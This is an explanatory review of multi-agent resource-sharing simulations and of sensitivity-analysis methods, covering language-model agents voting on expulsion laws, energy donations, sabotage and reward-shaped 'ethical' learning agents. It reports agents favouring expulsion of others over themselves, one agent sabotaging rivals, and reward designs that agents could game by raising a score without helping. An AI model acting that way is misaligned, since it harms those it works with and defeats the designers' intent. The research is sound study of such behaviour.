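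*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) varies the supply of fish in a version of GovSim's lake. Each of five agents needs 7 fish per round, and agents can pass laws, including laws that expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56, which sustains a catch of 28 per round, enough for four agents but not five. Expelling an agent breaks no rule in this simulation, but it harms one agent to save the others.

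Even in this setting, the agents usually rejected expulsion. Across all three supply levels, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be removed. They were also more willing to expel others than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3 per cent of the time when it named the proposer.

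Rehm then kept one expulsion law fixed while varying the scarcity and a short note in the prompt, such as a reminder of the agent's duty to the community or of its self-interest. With plenty of fish, the rate at which agents approved their own removal varied by at most 9 percentage points across five versions of the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, it varied by almost 90 points. Scarcity made the wording of the prompt matter far more, but it didn't push the agents consistently towards selfishness or sacrifice.

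Giving the community a reserve of 100 units at the start almost eliminated proposals to expel anyone. The reserve could cover a shortfall of 7 fish per round for all 12 rounds, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute it. In 10 of 40 runs, they distributed it well enough to keep all five members alive to the end.

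## Does sharing emerge by itself, or is it put in by the designer?

In several of the language-model simulations, a sentence in the prompt changed behaviour more than a shortage did. When agents share, then, the behaviour may have come from the designer rather than the situation. Researchers often call such sharing "emergent", but the word has several meanings, and the same behaviour can fit one and not another.

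### What "emergent" can mean

In the Commons Game, agents earned points only for eating apples, not for conserving them, yet they preserved the stock better late in training than they had earlier.

Sharing can be called emergent if the agents were not instructed to share. The prompt in the Survival Arena gives no guidance on strategy or cooperation, so Pasichnyk can call the agents' trades emergent in this sense. It applies only to language-model agents, since the others receive no instructions.

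The food-sharing model of Pereda and colleagues does not select for sharing directly. Agents copy whoever had enough to eat most often, so generosity spreads only if generous agents also eat well.

Sharing can be called emergent if the researcher did not predict it. This is the weakest sense of the word, because it depends on the researcher. Anyone who works through the two-agent model by hand can predict when sharing will help.

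Whether sharing counts as emergent also depends on whether one means a single act or a pattern across the group. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) use "emergence" for coordinated behaviour that arises across a whole population from purely local interactions, without a central institution. They add that, strictly, agents should have only local incentives, though the field also uses the word more loosely. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a naming game that fits the strict version. Two agents gain if they choose the same word and lose if they don't, but no agent has an incentive to make everyone agree. If the population settles on one word, that consensus is emergent, even though the matching within each pair was directly rewarded. Likewise, a designer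 can reward single gifts and still be surprised by the custom of giving that develops.

### Five sources of prosocial behaviour

| Source | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward term | Points for each donation | Remove the term and train the agents again |
| A stated goal | "Maximise the group's energy" | Change or delete the sentence |
| Built-in traits | A rule to help anyone in need | Start with random traits and let them change |
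| Pretraining | What a language model learned about sharing from text | Keep the world the same and change the model |
| A world where sharing benefits the giver | A partner who can help later | Change the constants until the benefit disappears |

These tests work only if the researcher changes one thing at a time. For example, removing the ethical reward from the Ethical Gathering Game left the donation box empty, which is good evidence that the reward caused the donations. Most DECIDE-SIM runs showed no sharing, but this is weak evidence of selfishness if no agent needed help.

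*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world of language-model agents that gather energy, reproduce, die and leave behind texts for others to read. The agents have no pre-specified objective, yet they developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at governance. A stated goal therefore can't be the cause, but the cooperation could still come from the agents' assigned personality traits or from their models' training on large amounts of text about human societies.

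### What a language model already knows

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models in an earlier naming-game experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues may simply have reproduced published findings from their training data. To check, they showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. They were worse at predicting how the whole population would behave.

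Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program makes agents keep only the last word that matched, which makes further matches on that word more likely. The consensus could therefore come partly from this rule in the code.

Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that the memory rule is a standard part of the game and that recognising the game doesn't explain the results. When they asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. If each pair then stuck to its first successful word, different pairs would keep different words and the population would never agree. Small groups of agents committed to another word could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the models were replaying a memorised outcome.

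This defence is fairly convincing for naming games, where all words are equally good and training can't determine which one wins. It is weaker for sharing, because the options aren't equivalent and a model's training data includes many texts that approve of generosity. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

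Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that using knowledge about the kind of task during training confounds claims about emergent capabilities, even without leaked test data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have seen, but doubt that the problem can be solved without strict control over the training data.

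A practical alternative is to look for sharing that doesn't fit the situation. If agents keep giving when it defeats their stated goal, as they do in The Energy Society, the goal alone can't explain the gifts.

### The Energy Society: two goals in the same world

Hansen and colleagues varied the agents' goal (their own energy or the group's total) separately from the rules of the world. Under both goals, the prompt also presented staying active as the primary motivation. Agents 1, 2 and 3 use language models of size 4, Agent 4 one of size 8 and Agent 5 one of size 9, so the last two use more energy per token.

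Each combination of goal and rules had five runs of 30 rounds. The next table combines the five agents from each agent's published averages. Donations are a share of all actions, shutdowns are the average share of runs in which an agent shut down at least once, and active rounds are out of a possible 150 per run.

| Variant | Donations, own goal | Donations, group goal | Shutdowns, own goal | Shutdowns, group goal | Active rounds, own goal | Active rounds, group goal |
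|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 12 jobs | 0% | 11% | 40% | 52% | 109 | 112 |
| Scarcity, 6 jobs | 0% | 12% | 40% | 52% | 106 | 108 |
| No discussion | Under 1% | 4% | 20% | 28% | 133 | 143 |
| No memory | Under 1% | 6% | 40% | 56% | 117 | 116 |
| No size penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 150 | 150 |

The goal largely determined whether agents donated. With the own-energy goal, Agents 4 and 5 shut down in every baseline run and no other agent revived them. With the group goal, 29 per cent of Agent 1's actions were donations, and Agents 4 and 5 received 59 donations between them over the five runs. Halving the number of jobs made almost no difference.

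But the group goal led to donations only when agents were shutting down. Without the size penalty, every agent stayed active and none donated, whatever the goal. This makes sense because a donation between two active agents doesn't change the total, and the donor gives up its chance to do a job that round.

Survival depended far more on the rules than on the group goal. The group goal added three active rounds per run in the baseline, while removing the size penalty added about 40. Removing the discussion saved the agents one round of token costs and added between 24 and 31 active rounds. The group goal mostly redistributed active rounds among the agents. Agent 5 stayed active for 10.4 rounds instead of 5.2, and Agent 4 for 19.2 instead of 14.0, but Agent 1's active rounds fell from 30 to 23.8, and it shut down in two of the five runs.

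### Gifts that reduced the total

Reviving the two largest agents probably worked against the group goal. In the competitive baseline, where donations don't affect the figures, Agent 5 earned 0.38 units of energy for every unit it spent, and Agent 4 earned 0.55. At that rate, Agent 5 would earn only about 38 units by spending a donation of 100. The group would have had more energy if the donor had kept the 100 units and done a job.

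Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's capacity to earn. If so, the agents misjudged that capacity, although their prompts showed other agents' energy levels and recent results. Alternatively, the models may have learned to help a group member in trouble, and the cooperative goal may trigger this habit. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

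Differences between models point to pretraining as well. Agents 1, 2 and 3 had the same price per token and the same goal, but ran on different models. Agent 1 (Gemma4-E4B) donated in 29 per cent of its actions, Agent 2 (Nemotron-3-Nano-4B) in 3 per cent and Agent 3 (Qwen3.5-4B) in 9 per cent. Some of the difference may come from how well each agent did at its jobs, though Agent 2 never shut down and still gave the least.

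Under the group goal, agents without memory also donated about half as much as in the baseline, even though they shut down slightly more often. Donations therefore don't simply rise and fall with the number of agents that need reviving.

### What the variants can't show

The own-energy goal wasn't a good test of whether selfish agents can learn to share. In the baseline, Agents 1, 2 and 3 stayed active for all 30 rounds without help and gained more energy than they used. The agents with energy to spare therefore had no need for a partner who might return the favour. A fairer test would expose every agent to occasional bad luck, as in the two-agent model.

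Jobs were also only mildly scarce in the scarcity variant, because each agent can attempt only one job per round and six jobs are still enough for five agents. If all five solved the most valuable jobs available, they would earn 3,700 units with 12 jobs (four at 800 and one at 500) and 2,800 with six (two at 800, two at 500 and one at 200), so the best possible income falls by 24 per cent. Agents 2 and 3 even became more efficient under the group goal, perhaps because they had fewer jobs to consider.

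Removing the size penalty made the cost of a token equal for all models, but it also lowered that cost. The penalty multiplies the cost by 2 for a model of size 4 and by 3 for a model of size 9, so removing it cut the cost by at least half for every model. Testing the effect of inequality alone would require raising the basic charge per token until the average cost was the same as before.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents harm one another by using 10 units to sabotage a job, which then yielded nothing. Only Agent 4 did this, four times across all its runs, and only with the own-energy goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill because sabotage was rarely useful. It took up the agent's whole action, and a rival's loss added nothing to the saboteur's own energy. Agents would have a stronger motive for sabotage if their goal were to finish with more energy than the others.

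The discussion gave agents an easier way to compete. With the own-energy goal, they more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward, and they sometimes asked for donations. All these results come from small models and five runs per setting, and Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change them considerably.

### A fairness reward in RAWL·E

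Learning agents have no pretraining in human ethics, so a designer who wants ethical behaviour has to build it in or create a world where it benefits the agent. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) build the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle into agents they call RAWL·E. The principle requires improving the position of whoever is worst off.

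Four agents collect berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to one another. In one scenario, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. In the other, tall agents can reach only berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. An agent starts with 5 units of health, loses 0.01 per step and gains 0.1 from each berry it eats. It needs at least 0.6 units of health to throw a berry. An episode starts with 12 berries and lasts up to 50 steps.

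The program measures well-being as the number of steps an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. After each action, an ethics module checks the lowest well-being in the group and adjusts the agent's reward:

| Event | Baseline agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Improving the lowest well-being | 0 | +0.4 |
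| Failing to improve it when possible | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate and colleagues reduced the RAWL·E agents' other rewards so that they wouldn't do better merely by receiving more reward. But the adjustment doesn't remove the incentive to throw. Suppose an agent has one berry and can either eat it or throw it to the worst-off agent. A baseline agent's immediate reward is 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. A RAWL·E agent's is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing, so it gets 0.5 more if it throws the berry.

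The results, averaged over 2,000 episodes per society and scenario, show the expected change:

| Measure | Allotments, baseline | Allotments, RAWL·E | Tall and short, baseline | Tall and short, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of throwing norms | 26.3 | 41.9 | 14.6 | 26.6 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
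| Length of episode in steps | 47.4 | 48.2 | 38.1 | 40.5 |

The clearest improvements are in well-being, which the ethics module rewards agents for improving. The differences in the fewest berries eaten by any agent are not statistically significant, and the differences in episode length are significant but negligible in size. Berries in an agent's bag count towards its well-being even if it never eats them, so throwing berries to another agent can raise the well-being score without feeding anyone.

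A norm in this study is a behaviour that at least 90 per cent of agents adopt, which in a group of four means all of them. One example is throwing a berry when one's own health is high and a neighbour's well-being is low. No agent is rewarded for making this a norm, so the norm is emergent in the group-level sense. The throwing itself is not emergent, even in the baseline, because agents receive a reward of 0.5 for every throw. Testing whether they would throw berries anyway would require a third society in which throwing earns no reward.

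At least one published value or rule must be wrong or incomplete, because the published constants don't fit the results. At a loss of 0.01 per step, an agent that never ate would still have 4.5 units of health after 50 steps, so no agent could die and the minimum of 0.6 for throwing would never matter. Yet the average episode lasted fewer than 50 steps, which can happen only if all four agents sometimes died early.

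Woodgate and colleagues varied several constants, including the number of agents (two or four), initial berries (8, 12 or 16), starting health (5 or 10), health loss (0.01 or 0.1) and the minimum level for throwing (three values). In their appendix, they list these ranges and report that the results were consistent across them, but they give no figures for individual values. Readers therefore can't tell whether RAWL·E's advantage grew or nearly disappeared in harsher settings.

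### Courage and generosity in BridgeWorld

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) starts from virtue ethics, which focuses on an agent's character rather than on rules or consequences. In its simulation, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island. Each day, they cross a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. They can tell others where the food is or lie, rescue a drowning agent or ignore it, and feed a beggar or refuse.

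Each agent has three virtues: courage, generosity and honesty. Each virtue is a number between −1 and +1 that starts at a random value and determines how the agent responds. For example, an agent gives food if its generosity is above 0. After each response, a learning rule strengthens or weakens the relevant virtue according to the agent's "eudaimonic type", the kind of outcome that counts as flourishing for it. A selfish type gains from ignoring others. A praise-and-blame type gains when others praise it for honesty, rescues and gifts, and loses when they blame it. A third type combines selfish and selfless rewards. Children replace agents that die, and have the average virtues of two parents or, 5 per cent of the time, random virtues.

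An agent starts with 5 units of energy, can store up to 10 and eats 1 per day. Finding food gives it 1.25 units. The food moves every four days, and on the first day nobody knows where it is, so an agent has a 1 in 4 chance of finding it. Even if every agent knew the location on the other three days, the average gain would be 1.25 × 3.25/4, or about 1.02 units per day, barely more than an agent eats. But an agent can ask only one other agent per day, so news of the location spreads too slowly, the average must fall below 1, and no set of virtues could keep every agent alive for long.

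An agent also has a 10 per cent risk of falling into the water each time it crosses to a food island. The strength of the current is a random number s between −1 and +1, and another agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than s. Both agents survive if the rescue succeeds, and both drown if it fails. The chance of failure is (1 + s)/2, so an attempt leads to 1 + s deaths on average, compared with one death if nobody tries. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only if s is below 0.

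If everyone has courage c and someone is there to help, the average number of deaths per fall is

1 − (1 − c²)/4.

The number of lives lost is 0.75 at a moderate courage of 0 but 1 at both extremes, where agents either always or never attempt a rescue. Moderate courage is best because of how the designer set the odds, which also makes the environment suit Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two vices.

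In some versions, agents could also copy the virtues of a "moral exemplar", a more successful agent of the same type. The next table shows average deaths per day over ten runs of 1,000 days, converted from Stenseke's scaled figures.

| Type of reward | Deaths per day | Deaths per day with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None, only inheritance | 12.3 | Not tested |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
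| Selfish and selfless combined | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Praise and blame reduced deaths only slightly compared with no reward. Stenseke explains that they encourage reckless rescues and excessive generosity, which fits the calculation above. An agent with positive generosity also gives away food without checking whether it has enough left, so an agent that has 2 units and gives away 1.25 starves that evening.

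Inheritance had an effect even without rewards. Agents that sacrificed themselves were more likely to die and had fewer children, and in one run average courage fell to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28. There were still about three fewer deaths per day than with agents trained to be selfish. Some prosocial behaviour can therefore persist in BridgeWorld without a reward, partly because mutations keep bringing it back.

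Stenseke adjusted the food value and the risk of falling until starvation and drowning were in balance, then kept the constants fixed throughout. With a lower risk of falling or more food per trip, sacrifices would be rarer, and praise and blame might do better. The paper is also inconsistent about begging. Selfish agents beg more according to the text but less under the printed formula, where a completely selfish agent never begs.

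### Ethical behaviour or reward-following?

Stenseke anticipates the objection that his agents are really consequentialists because outcomes guide their training. He replies that outcomes only shape the agent's character, which then produces the action. A trained agent responds to a drowning neighbour according to its courage, without calculating what it will gain. People also acquire virtues through praise and blame, and we don't usually say that an honest adult is merely following the rewards of childhood.

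Woodgate and colleagues argue that agents that learn norms by imitating others can end up copying unfair ones, since what a society does isn't necessarily what it ought to do. They give their RAWL·E agents the maximin principle, which philosophers have defended on grounds that don't depend on how other agents behave.

The case against calling such agents ethical is that the same mechanism works just as well with a different reward. Stenseke's selfish agents have the same virtues and the same learning rule as the others, but learn to let their neighbours drown. He concedes that they become virtuous only in the sense of getting better at being selfish. If RAWL·E's ethics module had the opposite sign, it would train agents to keep the worst-off agent poor. In both simulations, the designer makes the moral judgement and the agents learn behaviour that fits it.

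This objection persuasively explains where the ethics comes from, but it doesn't establish what the agents have learned. Testing that would require situations in which the reward no longer matches its purpose. In RAWL·E, one could add berries that count towards well-being but can't be eaten. An agent that kept throwing these to a starving neighbour would be improving a score rather than helping. In BridgeWorld, one could train agents with praise and blame, then switch off both, along with inheritance, but let learning continue. If the agents then stopped attempting rescues, their courage would have depended on praise and blame from others.

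## How can one tell whether a result depends on the chosen constants?

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and measuring how its results respond. In a resource-sharing simulation, the inputs include the constants, the random seed, the training of learning agents and the prompts of language-model agents. *‘One size does not fit all’* (2020) argues that no single method suits every agent-based model and that the choice should depend on the model's purpose. Some useful checks need no simulation, so it makes sense to begin with those.

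### Feasibility and reference policies

A researcher should first work out how often the supply could be divided so that every agent survives. In the two-agent food model with an upkeep of 2, both agents could survive three rounds in only one of 64 equally likely outcomes, so a survival rate near zero would not be evidence of selfishness.

The next step is to run the simulation with agents that follow fixed rules. One group never gives anything away and the other always shares equally. The difference between their survival rates is the gain from sharing:

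| Upkeep | No storage | One unit of storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +19/64 | +11/64 |
| 2 | −7/64 | −7/64 |

These reference policies can also be used to judge other agents. Suppose that trained agents survive three rounds in 30 per cent of runs at an upkeep of 1. Without storage, selfish agents survive in 12.5 per cent of runs and sharing agents in 42.2 per cent, so the trained agents have achieved about 59 per cent of the possible improvement over selfish agents. With one unit of storage, selfish agents survive in 37.5 per cent of runs, so the same 30 per cent would be worse than not sharing.

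### One constant at a time

The simplest experiment starts from a base setting and varies one constant over a wide range while the others stay fixed. If the base has an upkeep of 1 and no storage, adding storage lowers the gain from sharing by 8/64, and raising upkeep to 2 lowers it by 26/64. If the two effects added up, the gain after both changes would be −15/64. It is actually −7/64 because the effect of storage depends on upkeep, which statisticians call an interaction.

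Storage removes almost half of the gain from sharing when upkeep is 1, but makes no difference when upkeep is 2, where the result is −7/64 at both storage settings. A researcher who varied only storage at an upkeep of 2 could therefore wrongly conclude that storage never matters.

Varying one constant at a time can still reveal thresholds at which the outcome changes. CoMSES Net, an online library of simulation code, hosts a model in which agents harvest a resource that grows and spreads across a grid. Agents die if they can't meet their energy needs and reproduce if they gather enough. The model's developers used it to compare methods of sensitivity analysis. They varied 15 inputs separately, testing 11 values of each with ten runs per value, or 1,650 runs in total. For 11 of the 15 inputs, they found a point beyond which the population died out.

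One of these inputs was the rate at which the resource spreads between sites. With no spreading, emptied sites never recovered and the agents starved. With fast spreading, the population swung up and down more and more widely until it hit zero. The population survived only at rates in between. Testing only the lowest and highest rates would have shown extinction both times and missed the rate's effect on survival.

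### Several constants at once

Interactions between constants appear only when the constants vary together, but the number of settings to test then grows quickly. With nine constants at three levels each, it takes 19 settings to vary them one at a time and 19,683 (3⁹) to test every combination.

A common compromise is Latin hypercube sampling. To choose 100 settings, a program divides the range of each constant into 100 slices, then combines the slices at random, using each one exactly once. The sample covers the full range of every constant, however many constants there are, but contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

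The developers of the harvesting model also had to choose the width of the parameter ranges. When the starting population could be anything up to 1,000 agents, the population died out in almost 90 per cent of runs, so they lowered the limit to 400 to get enough surviving populations to study. This was a reasonable choice, but any average survival rate calculated across the runs depends on it.

### Sobol indices

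Once constants vary together, a researcher can ask how much of the variation in the results comes from each one. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer this question in terms of variance. For a result Y and a constant Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, one fixes the constant at a value, averages the result over all the other constants, and does the same for every other value. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance. It captures what the constant does by itself. The total index also includes its interactions:

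Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all constants except Xᵢ. It measures how much of the variance would remain, on average, if one knew every constant but this one. Both formulas assume that the constants vary independently.

The two-agent model is small enough to calculate by hand. Its four gains, in 64ths, are 19, 11, −7 and −7, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 129. The gains average 15 at one upkeep level and −7 at the other, with a variance of 121 between the two averages, so the first-order index of upkeep is 121/129, or 0.94. The averages for the two storage levels are 6 and 2, with a variance of 4, so storage has an index of 0.03. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.03.

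These indices depend heavily on the ranges. At an upkeep of 0.5, the gain from sharing is 19/64 without storage and 14/64 with it. If the researcher had compared upkeeps of 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, the ranking would have been reversed:

| Share of variance | Upkeep 1 or 2 | Upkeep 0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep alone | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Storage alone | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.05 |

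A claim that one constant "matters more" than another therefore means little without the ranges behind it.

Variance can also be a poor summary of simulation results. In one sample of 1,000 settings from the harvesting model, the 14 settings with the largest populations produced a quarter of the total variance. Even with 17,000 runs, many of the developers' estimates of the Sobol indices were very uncertain. The first-order indices added up to 0.46, which implies that interactions caused more than half of the variance. But the indices couldn't show whether an influential constant made the population larger or wiped it out. The developers recommend first varying one constant at a time to see the shape of each effect, then using a global method to look for interactions.

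### The boundary between regimes

A grid of upkeeps and storage capacities shows that sharing helps at some settings and harms at others, but not exactly where the change happens. A researcher can locate the boundary by bisection, testing the midpoint between a setting where sharing helps and one where it harms, keeping the half where the effect changes sign, and repeating. If the boundary lies between upkeeps of 1 and 2, five steps narrow it to a range about 0.03 units wide.

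For the two-agent model over three rounds, the whole map follows from arithmetic:

| Upkeep | Gain, no storage | Gain, one unit of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | +19/64 | +11/64 |
| Above 1, up to 4/3 | −7/64 | +1/64 |
| Above 4/3, up to 3/2 | −7/64 | −3/64 |
| Above 3/2, up to 5/3 | −7/64 | −5/64 |
| Above 5/3, up to 2 | −7/64 | −7/64 |

Storage moves the boundary from an upkeep of 1 to one of 4/3. At an upkeep of 1.2, two agents that both find food can each store 0.8 units. If only one finds food in the next round, they have 3.6 units between them and need 2.4. A lone agent can't benefit in the same way, because its store holds at most 1 unit, which is too little to cover a round without food.

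Storage lowers the gain from sharing when upkeep is 1, but when upkeep is slightly higher, it turns a loss from sharing into a small gain. Neither the four-cell table nor a Sobol index would show this reversal.

Results close to a boundary can also depend on how the computer rounds fractions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1, so an agent that gathers ten portions of 0.1 may starve at an upkeep of exactly 1. Running the simulation slightly above and below the boundary would show whether this happens.

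When a model has many constants, a researcher can first sort the results by regime. A later analysis of the harvesting model did this by separating settings in which the population survived from those in which it died out. The population survived in only 243 of 1,000 test settings. The regrowth rate had the strongest effect on the size of surviving populations but relatively little effect on whether they survived. The energy required to harvest mattered much more for survival, with the chance of survival varying by 47 percentage points across its range. Raising the limit on how much an agent could harvest at once made survival more likely but surviving populations smaller, and a single index for the average population would have mixed these two effects.

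### How many runs are enough?

Each setting needs repeated runs with different random seeds, because one run shows only one possible outcome. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. At an upkeep of 1, storage lowers the gain from sharing by 8/64, or 0.125. Measuring this requires estimating four survival rates, with and without sharing at both storage levels. With 100 runs for each rate, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.09, so the effect could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 runs for each, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

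These figures count one agent per run because two agents that share everything equally live or die together, so the second agent's outcome adds no information. Agents in the same run influence one another, so a run with 16 agents isn't equivalent to 16 independent runs.

The average of many runs can also be misleading. In 10,000 runs of the harvesting model at one setting of the constants, the population either died out or stayed around 100 agents. The average describes neither outcome, so a report should show the whole distribution. Chance accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance over the full range of settings, but near a boundary it determined whether the population survived.

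Using the same random seeds at every setting removes some of the noise from comparisons, because a lucky harvest at one setting also occurs at the others. Each setting still needs many different seeds. The Survival Arena's trade peak comes from a single run, so the experiment is clearly worth repeating with more seeds.

### A norm that later collapsed

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) repeated a simulation of social norms that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986. The simulation has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness is higher than the chance of being seen. It then gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees a defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, agents with high scores leave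 two offspring and those with low scores leave none, with occasional mutations.

Punishment alone doesn't keep agents from defecting, because punishing others leaves the punisher worse off while everyone shares the benefit. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm, which also lets agents punish those who saw a defection and didn't punish it. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and cooperation became the norm every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

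Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations, their results looked like Axelrod's, but the norm later collapsed in most runs. They also changed some of the constants and the rule for reproduction, with runs of 200,000 generations:

| Version with metanorms | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Original, after 100 generations | Established in almost all runs |
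| Original, after a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | Collapsed much sooner |
| Cost and penalty for punishing non-punishers divided by ten | Collapsed quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | Collapsed early and almost permanently |

The norm collapses because of its early success. Once agents are rarely bold, they defect only when they are unlikely to be seen. An agent that fails to punish such a defection is also unlikely to be caught, so vengefulness no longer gives an advantage and can drift down. When vengefulness is low enough, bold agents do well again and the norm breaks down.

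A larger gain from defecting protects the norm, which few people would expect. Agents stay a little bolder, their defections are easier to see, and agents that fail to punish them get caught more often. Galan and Izquierdo first found the effect in a simplified set of equations and then confirmed it by simulation.

The penalties in the original model were also extreme. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points by defecting, but lose up to 171 as punishment and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider smaller penalties more realistic, since people who complain about a latecomer seldom complain as strongly about colleagues who say nothing.

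One could object that a million generations may be irrelevant to any real society, whose rules would change long before then. Galan and Izquierdo reply that a generation in the model has no fixed length in real time, and that whether metanorms can sustain cooperation is a question about the long run. The norm also collapses quickly with smaller penalties, so their case doesn't rest on run length alone. They stress that Axelrod couldn't have run such an analysis on 1986 computers.

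The mutation rate determines whether the starting conditions matter in the long run. At any positive rate they don't, because a population can eventually move from any state to any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that this isn't true at a rate of zero, where a population whose agents all have the same strategy would stay that way forever. A researcher who switches mutation off to simplify a model may therefore change the result.

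### Extra checks for learning agents

A learning agent's behaviour depends on the constants of both its learning procedure and its environment. Barfuss and colleagues illustrate this with two agents in a public goods game that can collapse from a prosperous state into a degraded one. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse per step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step until the environment recovers, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening in each step.

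Barfuss and colleagues tested 250 random initial strategies for each discount factor. The agents always learned to defect when the discount factor was below 0.7 and always learned to cooperate when it was above 0.85. In between, the result depended on their initial strategies. Average cooperation rose smoothly across this middle range, even though each pair ended up either cooperating fully or not at all.

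The agents also learned more slowly near the transition. Two of the calculated learning paths seemed to settle after about 180 steps and barely changed for more than 200 steps. One then moved to full cooperation and the other to full defection. A researcher who stopped when the curve looked flat would have reported a temporary result.

The order in which values are tested can also affect the result. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until it reached about 0.7. An experiment that carries trained agents from one setting to the next can therefore give different results from one that trains new agents for each setting. These findings come from equations that average out the randomness of learning, so noisier agents may not have such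 clear thresholds.

The scale of the rewards is easy to overlook. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change what an agent learns. In the equations of Barfuss and colleagues, an action's probability grows in proportion to e^(αδ), where α is the learning rate and δ is how much better the action turned out than expected. If δ is proportional to the rewards, multiplying them by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. For example, if two equally likely actions have values of δ that differ by 0.1 and the learning rate is 1, the better action has a probability of 52 per cent after one update. With rewards ten times as large, its probability is 73 per cent, and the agents may commit to a strategy before they have explored others.

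Adding the same number to every reward can change which policy is best if agents can die. An agent that loses 1 point for every step it lives scores higher by dying early. If the designer adds 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step, so living longer raises its score.

Finally, a researcher should test trained agents with constants that were not used in training. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, notes that researchers already test learning agents in unfamiliar situations, such as with new partners. The two-agent model shows why they should also vary the constants. At an upkeep of 1 without storage, an agent that splits everything equally behaves exactly like one that gives away only what it can't eat, so tests at that upkeep can't distinguish the two policies. At an upkeep of 2, however, only the equal split lowers the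 agents' chances of survival.

### Extra checks for language-model agents

With language-model agents, the prompt's wording, the model version and the random sampling of words can all change a result. Researchers can test each of these as they would any other constant.

Wording can interact with scarcity, just as storage interacts with upkeep. In Rehm's 2026 fishing simulation, a short note in the prompt strongly affected how agents voted on their own expulsion, but only when fish were fatally scarce. Testing different wordings only when fish were plentiful would have made the note seem harmless. Researchers should therefore test several versions of the prompt, all with the same meaning, at every level of scarcity.

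The choice of model can matter more than the constants. In the 2025 DECIDE-SIM experiment, the number of violations differed far more between models than between levels of scarcity. Conclusions drawn from one language model could therefore be wrong for another. A company may also update or withdraw a hosted model while keeping its product name.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied what agents could see while keeping the model and base prompt fixed. Groups of ten agents, all using the open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds. Each group had between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one agent observe another's past actions. More links tended to improve the result, or leave it unchanged, in the three games where an individually attractive choice also served the group. They tended to worsen it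 in the other three, which involved free-riding or crowding. In the public goods game, groups did best with no links.

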